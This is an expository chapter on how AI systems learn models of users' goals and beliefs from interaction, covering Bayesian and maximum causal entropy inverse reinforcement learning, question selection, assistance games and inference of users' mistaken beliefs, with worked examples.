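# Learning Models of Human Users from Interaction, and Using Them to Explain

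## What a model of a user contains and what it is for

An AI system that helps people or explains its own behaviour to them relies on a model of the user, which can be wrong or missing even in ordinary situations. For example, a programmer gets a ModuleNotFoundError when running a Python program, concludes that a package is missing, and asks a coding assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but in a different Python environment (a self-contained set of packages) from the one the program is using. If the assistant just reinstalls the package as asked, the error will return.

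Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who introduce their benchmark *BASIS* with this case, also examined records of real coding sessions to see how common such gaps are. They judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. This was an exploratory study of programming, so the share of flawed instructions could be quite different in tutoring or household robotics. But 89.4% of the flawed cases contained direct or strong contextual evidence about the user's state of mind, so the agents usually had evidence they could have used.

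A user model is a system's representation of the goals, beliefs, knowledge or expectations of a particular person or group. In the Python case, it needs to contain only the programmer's goal (a program that runs) and belief (that the package is missing). An assistant with both can work out that the request serves the goal only if the belief is true, and check the environment first.

### Describing a task

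Most of the research on learning user models borrows its description of wants and beliefs from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard way to write down a task in which actions have uncertain results. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, use the example of a warehouse robot that carries packages from racks to a dispatch chute. It recharges at a docking station, and it also has to stop there for a quality check whenever it picks up a fragile box. The parts of its MDP are:

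- The states: every situation the task can be in, such as where the robot is, what it is carrying and how much charge it has left.
- The actions: what the robot can do, such as move one cell or pick up a box.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On some cells the robot slips with probability 0.25 and stays put, so a move from there succeeds with probability 0.75.
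- The reward function, R(s, a, s′): a score for each such step. It stands for what someone wants, so a delivered box might score high and a flat battery very low.
- The discount factor, γ, at least 0 and below 1: how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5 today.

Many versions add a probability for each starting state, such as the battery's charge when the shift begins. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward.

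The same parts can describe a person. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the transition function represents what they think their actions do, which may differ from what the actions actually do.

### From wants and beliefs to choices, and back

People do not follow optimal policies, even by their own lights. The usual allowance for this is to assume a noisily rational user (also called Boltzmann-rational), who picks better actions more often but not always. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward that the user expects from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Then the probability of the action is

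P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every available action b.

The number β sets how reliable the user is. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows the user comes closer to always taking the best action.

Suppose the programmer has only two options, to ask for a reinstall or to check the environment. To someone who thinks the package is missing, the reinstall might be worth 2 and the check 0. With β = 1, the probability of asking for the reinstall is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. With β = 0.5, it drops to 0.73. Only the difference between the values matters, so 12 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 0.

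*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula from the fairly weak assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. If nothing else is known about the person, the formula gives the distribution with the fewest additional assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

The formula is still a simplification, and sometimes a harmful one. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review of the psychology for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) say that the assumption of human rationality is false, since psychologists have documented systematic departures from it since the 1970s. Random noise is a poor description of a mistake that someone makes every time. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, trace some of these repeated mistakes to the user's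 beliefs about how the world responds. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so a player steering a simulated spacecraft can do badly while acting almost optimally for the physics they have in mind. The formula can accommodate this if Q is computed from the transition function the user believes in, but it goes wrong if the modeller uses the real one.

Bayes' rule runs the calculation in the other direction, from a choice to the person behind it:

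P(hypothesis | choice) ∝ P(choice | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that the programmer thinks the package is missing and 0.7 that the programmer suspects the environment. A programmer who thinks the package is missing would ask for a reinstall with probability 0.88. One who suspects the environment would value the two options the other way round and ask for a reinstall with probability 0.12. When the request comes in, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the matching probability of the request, which gives 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 and 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, the probability that the programmer mistakenly thinks the package is missing is 0.76. A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise it to 0.96.

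The hypothesis can be about anything that affects the choice. Jeon and colleagues update over reward functions, while Ruan and colleagues write the same rule for beliefs about the state of the world. The exact sum is often infeasible to compute with a realistic number of hypotheses, so methods either approximate it or keep only the best-fitting hypothesis.

### Two models that are easy to confuse

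A user's task model is what they want and believe when acting for themselves. The user also has a model of the system, made up of their beliefs about its goals, abilities and surroundings, and judges its behaviour by those beliefs.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, keep separate symbols for the two and point out a difference in kind. A person can carry out the plans that follow from their own task model. Their model of a robot is only a set of expectations, and the robot may be unable to do what they expect. (The first half is an idealisation, given what people believe about inertia.)

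The warehouse shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a new employee carries boxes alongside the robot. In the employee's own task model, every step lands where it should, and what matters is getting boxes to the chute quickly. Their model of the robot could depart from this in three ways:

- In the transition function: they have heard that the robot slips on some cells, but assume it is out for speed as they are.
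- In the reward function: they assume it moves as surely as they do, but think its job is to protect fragile boxes however long that takes.
- In both at once.

None of these has to match the robot's actual MDP. In the original example, the employee is puzzled when the robot stops its deliveries and heads for an odd spot on the floor, which is the docking station. The employee may not know that the station recharges the robot, or may not know the rule about fragile boxes. They may also know about recharging but assume that the battery is full, in which case telling them what the station does would not help.

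The user's model of the system is the harder of the two to learn from behaviour. Watching the employee carry boxes would reveal little about it. The system cannot rely on asking for a demonstration either, because, as Sreedharan and colleagues note in the warehouse paper, people may be unable to produce the behaviour that their model of an agent implies.

A user's mistaken beliefs about an AI system can cause harm. The proposal for the workshop *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list only tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out. This user may unintentionally send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company.

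### Predicting, assisting, explaining

Which model a system needs depends on what it is for.

Predicting what someone will do requires knowing their model of the task. When they are reacting to the system, their model of the system matters too. For example, a pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car is acting partly on what they expect the car to do.

To assist a user, a system also needs the task model, and must compare it with how the world really works. It can then correct either the user's action or the user's belief. Reddy and colleagues correct the action by inferring where the player of a Lunar Lander game is trying to go, given the physics the player seems to believe in, and then taking the action that gets there under the real physics. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a novice cook who is about to boil an egg in the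 microwave. Telling the cook to use a pot prevents that accident. Explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed, liquid-filled shell also prevents a later accident with a whole potato. In their study with 20 users, guidance of this second kind corrected 90% of the misconceptions. Correcting beliefs seems clearly better when the person will face similar tasks again, but it is of little use when they have only half a second to act.

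To explain its behaviour, a system needs the user's model of it, because the user needs an explanation for whatever departs from that model. Behaviour is explicable when it matches what the user expected. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues measure explicability by the distance between the system's plan and the nearest plan the user expected. The system can close the gap by doing what the user expects, even if that makes its own plan worse, or by telling the user facts that change the expectation, which is called model reconciliation.

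These uses are easy to confuse. Explaining a robot's detour to an employee is a different task from tutoring the employee to correct their beliefs about carrying boxes, and doing one does not accomplish the other.

### What interaction gives a system to learn from

The evidence is more varied than the word "behaviour" suggests, but Jeon and colleagues offer a method that covers much of it. They treat whatever the person did as a choice, work out what else the person could have done, and translate each option into something the system can score, usually a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions).

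| Evidence | What the user picks, and from what | What it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One way of doing the task, out of all possible ways | Task model |
| Correction | One adjustment to the system's behaviour, out of all possible adjustments | Task model, mostly wants |
| Comparison | The better of two behaviours | Task model, mostly wants |
| Judgement of the system's behaviour | A rating, or "expected" versus "unexpected" | Wants for a rating, the model of the system for an expectation |
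| Answer to a question | One reply, out of those the question allows | Either model, depending on the question |
| Conversation | What to say, and what to leave out | Either model, often both |

Different kinds of evidence rule out different possibilities about what a user wants. In a small navigation task with a rug and a goal, Jeon and colleagues show that a comparison between two paths can reveal that the user wants the robot off the rug, but nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration narrows down both the user's preference about the rug and the goal. Pressing the off switch also counts as a comparison, between stopping here and whatever was about to happen, because the person could have let the robot carry on. The method's weak point is its list of alternatives. When the system has to guess what else the person could have done, a bad guess leads to bad conclusions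 about what they want.

Statements about general features may be more useful than their rarity in practice suggests. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback across ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions ("situations like this are good") and preferences between two descriptions. With error-free feedback, the two descriptive kinds generally did best. But a program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the result is about how much information each kind can carry, and real people may be much worse at giving some kinds than others.

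It also matters whether the person knows that someone is learning from them. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which some participants just did a navigation task and others did it while showing an observer which squares were good or bad. The same learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from the second group.

Researchers more often study the user's model of the system by asking users directly. Sanchez and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting as methods. They warn that each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare.

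### Where the idea comes from

*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) dates user modelling to the late 1970s, when Perrault, Allen and Cohen were trying to make computers infer a speaker's beliefs and goals from dialogue. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels by matching readers to stereotypes using very little information. Tutoring software needed a more exact model. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Alkhatlan and Kalita, 2018) lists a model of the student among the four standard parts of such a program. Some tutors also compared each step of a student's work with a library of common mistakes and kept a running probability that the student had mastered each skill. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes a Microsoft project that used Bayesian models to infer software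 users' needs from their background, actions and queries. The project's prototypes were the basis for the Office Assistant in Office '97.

The MDP version came from psychology and machine learning. Psychologists proposed that people understand each other by inverse planning, which means assuming that others plan sensibly and working back from their actions to their goals and beliefs. Machine learning researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The two approaches use largely the same mathematics, but Ho and Griffiths point out that the psychologists want to explain how people infer so much from a few observations, while the engineers often fit models to large sets of expert demonstrations.

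### How much of the user to learn

Kass and Finin observed in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* that user models vary greatly with the requirements of the situation. In MDP terms, the choice is whether to learn a full model of the user or only what the model's intended use requires.

Full models get large quickly. In a warehouse of 100 cells with four possible moves, a table of transition probabilities has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries, and adding charge or cargo to the state makes it larger. Starting from a partly known model can still leave many possibilities. Sreedharan and colleagues show in the textbook that k uncertain facts about the actions leave 2ᵏ possible models, which is just over a million for twenty facts.

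The narrow alternative is to predict only what the system needs for its task. A robot that only explains itself could predict whether the employee will find a given step explicable after hearing a given set of messages. Sreedharan and colleagues train such a predictor, called a labelling model, on users' yes-or-no judgements, without explicitly modelling what anyone wants or believes. A system can predict choices the same way. Ho and Griffiths report that with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological theories tended to predict people's choices better than off-the-shelf machine learning, but with about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network outperformed every existing theory.

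A narrow model applies to fewer tasks than a full one. A network trained on gambles can struggle even with a closely related kind of decision, and a labelling model cannot predict how the employee will carry the next box. A full model could in principle make both predictions, because wants and beliefs carry over to new tasks, but only if the evidence is good enough to distinguish the right model from the many wrong ones that would otherwise fit equally well.

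## Inferring what a user wants from what the user does

Learning a reward function from behaviour takes four steps:

1. Collect some behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes.
2. Assume a link from reward to behaviour, usually that the user is noisily rational.
3. Score each candidate reward function by how likely it makes that behaviour.
4. Combine the scores with the starting probabilities, and keep a probability for every candidate.

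Suppose a user drives to work by route A or route B, and a navigation app has to learn which one they prefer. A user who prefers A values A at 2 and B at 0, and a user who prefers B has the reverse values. With β = 1, either user picks their preferred route with probability 0.88. If the app starts from even odds, the probability that the user prefers B rises to 0.88 after one choice of B and to 0.98 after a second. A choice of A on the third day would lower it to 0.88.

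The app can also use these probabilities to predict the user's next choice. After two choices of B, the probability of B on the third day is 0.87. This is lower than 0.98 because even someone who prefers B takes A about one time in eight.

The calculation assumes that the user's beliefs about the routes are correct. Someone who prefers A but wrongly thinks it is closed would also choose B twice, and the app would draw the wrong conclusion.

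### Bayesian IRL

Most tasks have more than one step, so the value of an action depends on what the user can do afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), apply the same reasoning to a whole MDP. If the user took action aᵢ in state sᵢ, for i = 1 to k, then

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [exp(β Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Zᵢ]

Each bracket is the noisily rational formula, where Q\* is calculated for someone who acts optimally under R from then on, and Zᵢ is the sum in the denominator. Multiplying the terms is valid if the user follows one fixed policy, because each choice is then separate evidence about R.

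Ramachandran and Amir keep a distribution over reward functions because behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single one. In their example, an expert takes an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any of the three would explain the action.

The starting distribution, or prior, P(R) can encode what the modeller already knows. If only a few states are goals, the prior can favour reward functions that are high in a few states and low in the rest. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, the reward is about the same whether or not a door is locked.

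Nobody can list every possible reward function, so the method samples them with a random walk. It starts from an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. The walk accepts the change if the new reward function is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new function's probability divided by the old one's. Over time, the walk visits reward functions about in proportion to their probabilities. Finding the optimal policy for each candidate takes the most computation, so the algorithm keeps the previous policy and updates it only when another action has become better. On random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, the estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm that returned a single answer.

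The distribution also matters when the system acts. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function. Suppose the app can also recommend a route C, which either kind of user would value at 1.5. If both kinds are equally likely, A and B are each worth 1 on average, so C is the best recommendation even though neither kind of user likes it most. After the user chooses B once, the average value of B rises to 1.76, and the app should recommend B.

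### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach to the shortage of information. Many distributions over behaviour match the demonstrations equally well, and their method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable. This avoids assuming anything about the user that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the later "causal" version as the most popular form of IRL. It rests on three equations:

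Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], with the sum running over every next state s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum running over every action a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two equations are the soft Bellman equations, and Q is the soft Q function. The log-sum acts as a softened maximum, where the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent uses the largest Q. For the driver who prefers B, V is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13. Of this, 1.76 is the reward the driver can expect, and 0.37 is a bonus for being unpredictable. The third equation is the noisily rational formula again, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The soft equations assume that the user will keep making mistakes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's version of Bayesian IRL values each action as if the user would act perfectly from then on.

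To learn from demonstrations, the method usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the road or number of left turns. It then repeats a loop:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, working backwards from the last step, to get a policy.
2. Calculate how much of each feature this policy would collect on average.
3. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of, and lower the weight of any that they contain less of.

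The loop stops when the two sets of totals match. Suppose the driver takes B on eight days out of ten, and the only features record which route the driver took. With equal weights, the policy takes B half the time, so the loop raises the weight on B and lowers the weight on A. The weights stop changing when B's is 1.39 higher than A's, because log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.

Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward function is a weighted sum of features and there are enough demonstrations, this loop also finds the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. With this second justification, researchers can replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The original entropy argument no longer applies, but the method seems to work well in practice.

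The word "causal" matters when actions have uncertain results. The simpler 2008 formula gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Gleave and Toyer warn against using it when outcomes are uncertain. If a shortcut is fast on some days and jammed on others, the formula treats the speed of the fast trips as partly the driver's choice, when it was luck, and so predicts too much risk-taking. Causal entropy avoids this by conditioning each action only on what the driver could have known at the time.

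The standard form of maximum causal entropy IRL returns a single reward function, with no measure of how certain that function is. But researchers have used it with raw images and simulated robots, while Gleave and Toyer note that Bayesian IRL had only worked in fairly simple environments by 2022. Both methods also need the transition function the user believes in, which describes how the user thinks actions change the environment. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of users with mistaken beliefs about these changes when it used the real transition function.

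### Comparisons and corrections

Demonstrating a task is often hard, particularly with a robot arm that has many joints. It is easier to watch two trajectories and pick the better one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each error-free comparison splits the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side.

A single demonstration usually rules out more possible weights than a single comparison, as with the rug and the goal. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of comparisons leaves strictly fewer possible weights than the full set of demonstrations or the full set of corrections. A demonstration only ranks the best path above other paths from the same starting point, while comparisons can rank any two paths, including two bad ones or two that start in different places. Since no user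 will answer every possible comparison, the result is little help in choosing which type of evidence to ask for when the user has ten minutes.

Physical corrections fall somewhere between the two. For example, a user might push a robot arm away when it carries a cup too close to a laptop. In the method Jeon and colleagues describe, the system bends the planned path smoothly through the point where the user pushed the arm, keeping both ends fixed. It then treats the bent path as the user's choice out of all the paths that other pushes would have produced. A simpler version treats the push as a comparison in which the user prefers the corrected path to the original.

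Recent work uses more of the information in each correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the timing of the correction, by comparing stretches of the robot's behaviour leading up to it. This seems sensible, since someone who lets the robot carry on for five seconds before grabbing it has also given some information about those five seconds. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a second way to correct the robot, by changing the scene instead of the robot's path.

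### Choosing what to ask

A system that asks questions can choose the ones that will teach it most. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

H is entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the user's reward function, averaged over the reward functions the user might have. This second term is high when the user would find the options hard to tell apart. So a good question is one whose answer the system cannot predict but the user can give with confidence.

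If the user is equally likely to prefer either of the two routes, the answer to "A or B?" has an entropy of 1 bit. Noise in the user's answer accounts for 0.53 bits of that, so the question gains 0.47 bits of information about the user's preference. If the choice is between two almost identical versions of A, the answer also has an entropy of 1 bit, but the user would be guessing, so noise accounts for all of it and the gain is 0.

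The gain falls as the system learns. If the first answer is B, asking again would gain 0.21 bits, and after a second B it would gain only 0.04. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question and prove that, for this objective, the system should stop as soon as no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the app would ask the driver twice and then stop.

A popular earlier method, volume removal, picked the question that would eliminate the most candidate reward functions on average. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this objective is highest when all the options in a question are identical, even though the answer to such a question teaches the system nothing. The method worked in practice because the search tended to settle on other questions, but these could still be very hard to answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres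 per second.

The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people in simulations and 12 people using a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks where the researchers checked this, participants also preferred the behaviour that came from those questions. The information-gain method depends on its model of how people answer, so if that model is wrong about what people find easy, the system will choose the wrong questions.

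Another weakness of information gain is that it counts all uncertainty about the user equally, whether or not it affects what the system should do. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) measure a question by how much the answer should improve the result. Without route C, the app can expect a value of 1 if it recommends A or B straight away and 1.76 if it asks first and follows the answer, so the question is worth 0.76. With C available, the app can get 1.5 without asking, so the same question is worth only 0.26. The information gain is 0.47 bits in both cases.

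Their assistant, REVOIR, does this in ordinary language. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the predicted result, allowing for the burden of asking, is better than that of acting now. On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often acted without asking. Language models played the users in these tests, and real users may be less patient about correcting mistakes.

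### Telling the user what is missing

Sometimes the system needs another demonstration and has to find a way to get a useful one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop, or does care but was too busy to show it.

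The model gives each feature i its own βᵢ, which represents how reliably the person attended to that feature. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ), where φᵢ is the amount of feature i and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θᵢ is.

When people attend to a feature, it tends to vary little between their demonstrations. So the robot measures how much each feature varies and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where the demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it. A language model first filters out features that probably have nothing to do with the task. The robot then names the feature the person probably ignored ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named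 feature a high β and the others a low one.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions:

- Unguided: the robot asked for demonstrations and gave no other information.
- Rollout: the robot first showed what it would currently do.
- Explanation: the robot first named the feature it was unsure about.

Each participant completed all three conditions, with two tasks per condition and three demonstrations per task. The researchers measured normalised reward recovery. To calculate it, they learned a reward function from each participant's demonstrations together with a fixed initial set, used it to select trajectories, and scored those trajectories on the true objectives, relative to the range of possible scores.

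| Condition | Mean change in normalised reward | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 5 |

Explanation did better than each of the other conditions by a statistically significant but small absolute margin. Most of this advantage seems to come from how the system used the demonstrations. In the main comparison, only the explanation condition used the separate β values, because the researchers had grounds for assuming what people were attending to only in that condition. Without those values, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers used the separate values in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

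The explanations changed how people acted. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature named in the explanation, but after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. Merker and colleagues found no significant difference in workload.

The study did not test whether the robot could find the gap by itself, because the robot always named the right feature. It usually could find the gap in simulation, where the demonstrators behaved as the model assumed. The researchers also gave participants four objectives to work towards, whereas someone teaching a robot their own preferences may not know how much they care about the laptop when the robot asks.

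### Learning while helping

The methods so far mostly separate learning from helping. An assistance game combines them. The user and the assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the user knows its parameters, θ. Both try to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᵁ, aₜᴬ; θ)]

where aₜᵁ and aₜᴬ are the actions of the user and the assistant at step t. The assistant does best by working out θ from what the user does, so it has a reason to ask, to wait, or to start with the parts of the job that it is sure about. An early name for the framework was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. REVOIR treats a conversation as a game of this kind.

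For years, experiments with assistance games typically had about ten possible reward functions or fewer, because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to a game based on Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a tree search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions during training.

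The assistant also needs a model of how the user behaves given a goal, and the standard assumption did badly here. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with recordings of five people building houses:

| Model of the player | Prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
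| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational player built much faster than people do and predicted their next move poorly. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. A combination of the two predicted single moves nearly as well and built at close to human speed, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

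That assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks that real players had to place or break. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that an assistant can use a learned model of people to help them, although it comes from a game where every goal is an arrangement of blocks and the designers know how to score it.

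*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which the user and the assistant both learn over many rounds. Their average shortfall from about 63% of the best achievable result shrinks towards zero. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a robot can solve a game exactly while it is running if a single step can settle what the user wants. Such robots treat the user's actions as partly intended to inform them, and the paper acknowledges a concern from earlier work that this may make them more sensitive to errors in the user model. A user who was just doing the task, without trying to teach the robot, could lead it to the wrong goal.

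## Inferring how a user thinks the world works

A driver may take route B because they prefer it or because they wrongly believe route A is closed. To avoid mistaking the false belief for a preference, the navigation app has to assign probabilities to what the driver might believe as well as to what they might want.

Suppose that anyone who thinks A is closed values it at −2, because they expect to meet a barrier and turn back. The app starts with even odds on the preference and, separately, even odds on the belief. It then sees the driver choose B once:

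| Driver prefers | Driver thinks A is | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing B | Probability of this row after one choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A | closed | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| B | open | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| B | closed | −2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

The probability that the driver prefers A is now 0.35. It would be 0.12 if the app assumed that the driver's beliefs were correct. If the driver chooses B again, the probability falls only to 0.31, compared with 0.02 under that assumption. Repeated choices of B add little evidence because a driver who prefers A but thinks it is closed chooses B exactly as often as one who prefers B and knows that A is open.

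A trip with a known purpose is more useful. Suppose the driver has to collect a parcel from a shop on route A, so the app can set the value of A to 2 if it is open and the value of B to 0. If the driver takes B anyway, the probability that they think A is closed rises to 0.88. When they later take B on an ordinary day, the probability that they prefer A falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, because someone who thinks A is closed would probably take B whichever route they preferred.

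### The missing next state

Learning a real transition function is fairly simple. The system records many cases of a state, an action and the next state, then either counts how often each next state follows a given state and action or trains a model to predict the next state.

This does not work for a user's internal dynamics, meaning the transition function the user believes in. The system records the state, the action and the real next state, but not the next state the user expected, so a model trained on those records would learn the real transition function. For example, a player who fires an engine too late and crashes may have expected a soft landing, but the record only contains the crash. The system has to infer the expectation from the player's decision to wait.

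### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues solve this problem with a method called inverse soft Q-learning. It learns the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals, and a system can then use those beliefs to infer what the user wants in other tasks. The method assumes that the user acts nearly optimally for their internal dynamics, that these beliefs stay the same throughout, and that the system already knows the real dynamics. It has four parts:

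1. Record the user's states and actions on several training tasks, where task i has a known reward function Rᵢ.
2. Give each task its own soft Q function, Qᵢ, but use one internal transition function, T, for all of them. The goals differ between tasks, but the user's beliefs do not.
3. Look for Q functions that make the recorded actions as likely as possible, where the probability of an action is exp(Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)), as in maximum causal entropy IRL.
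4. Require each Qᵢ to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for Rᵢ and T. In other words, the error δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s, a, s′) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)] must be zero for every state and action.

The third part alone gives no information about the user's beliefs, because T does not appear in it. The fourth part connects Q to T. The choices determine Q and the rewards are already known, so the method has to adjust T until the equation holds.

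In the parcel trip, let p be the probability the driver gives to A being open. Then Q for route A is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, and Q for route B is 0. If the driver takes B on 88% of many trips, Q must be 2 higher for B than for A, because log(0.88 / 0.12) = 2. So 4p − 2 = −2 and p = 0, which means the driver is sure A is closed. If the driver takes B on half the trips, p is 0.5.

It is hard to enforce the Bellman equation exactly while searching for the best fit. Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method, which adds the squared errors to the quantity that the search minimises:

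cost = −Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions in all tasks, and the second runs over every task, state and action. The constant ρ sets the size of the penalty for violating the equation. Gradient descent adjusts the Q functions and T together. In tasks with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, the method cannot check every state, so it checks a sample from random play. It also assumes that the user expects a single outcome from each action, which reduces the sum over next states to one term.

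### Why one task is not enough

With a single training task, the method can find internal dynamics that explain the user's choices but make no sense. If the user is always trying to reach the same square, everything they do is consistent with a belief that they will land on that square at the next step, wherever they are and whatever they press.

Reddy and colleagues use two remedies. One is to train on several tasks with different targets. The user has the same beliefs in all of them, and pressing one button in one square cannot lead to every target at once.

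The other remedy is the action intent prior, which assumes that the user expects something that a real action could bring about. A user might press "left" and expect to move down, but would not expect to jump across the grid. The internal dynamics then take the form

T(s, a, s′) = Σ f(b | s, a) T_real(s, b, s′), with the sum running over every action b.

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a user who presses a in state s expects the effect of b. In a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, f has only 784 entries to learn, compared with 9,604 in an unrestricted table for T.

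In principle, the method could also learn the rewards on the training tasks, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct internal dynamics too difficult to learn.

### Tests with simulated users

In the grid of 49 squares, Reddy and colleagues simulated users who had mixed up the four direction buttons. One user had the same mix-up in every square, while another had different mix-ups in different squares. The learned dynamics became more accurate with more training tasks, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to learn. The action intent prior helped with the consistent mix-up, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed between squares.

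In a second test, a simulated user had to move an object to a target with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user acted as if they controlled velocity and as if the object had no inertia. As a result, the object swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method correctly inferred both mistakes from the user's actions.

Maximum causal entropy IRL also recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations when it used the learned internal dynamics instead of the real ones. Such demonstrations are sensible given what the user believes but work poorly in the real world.

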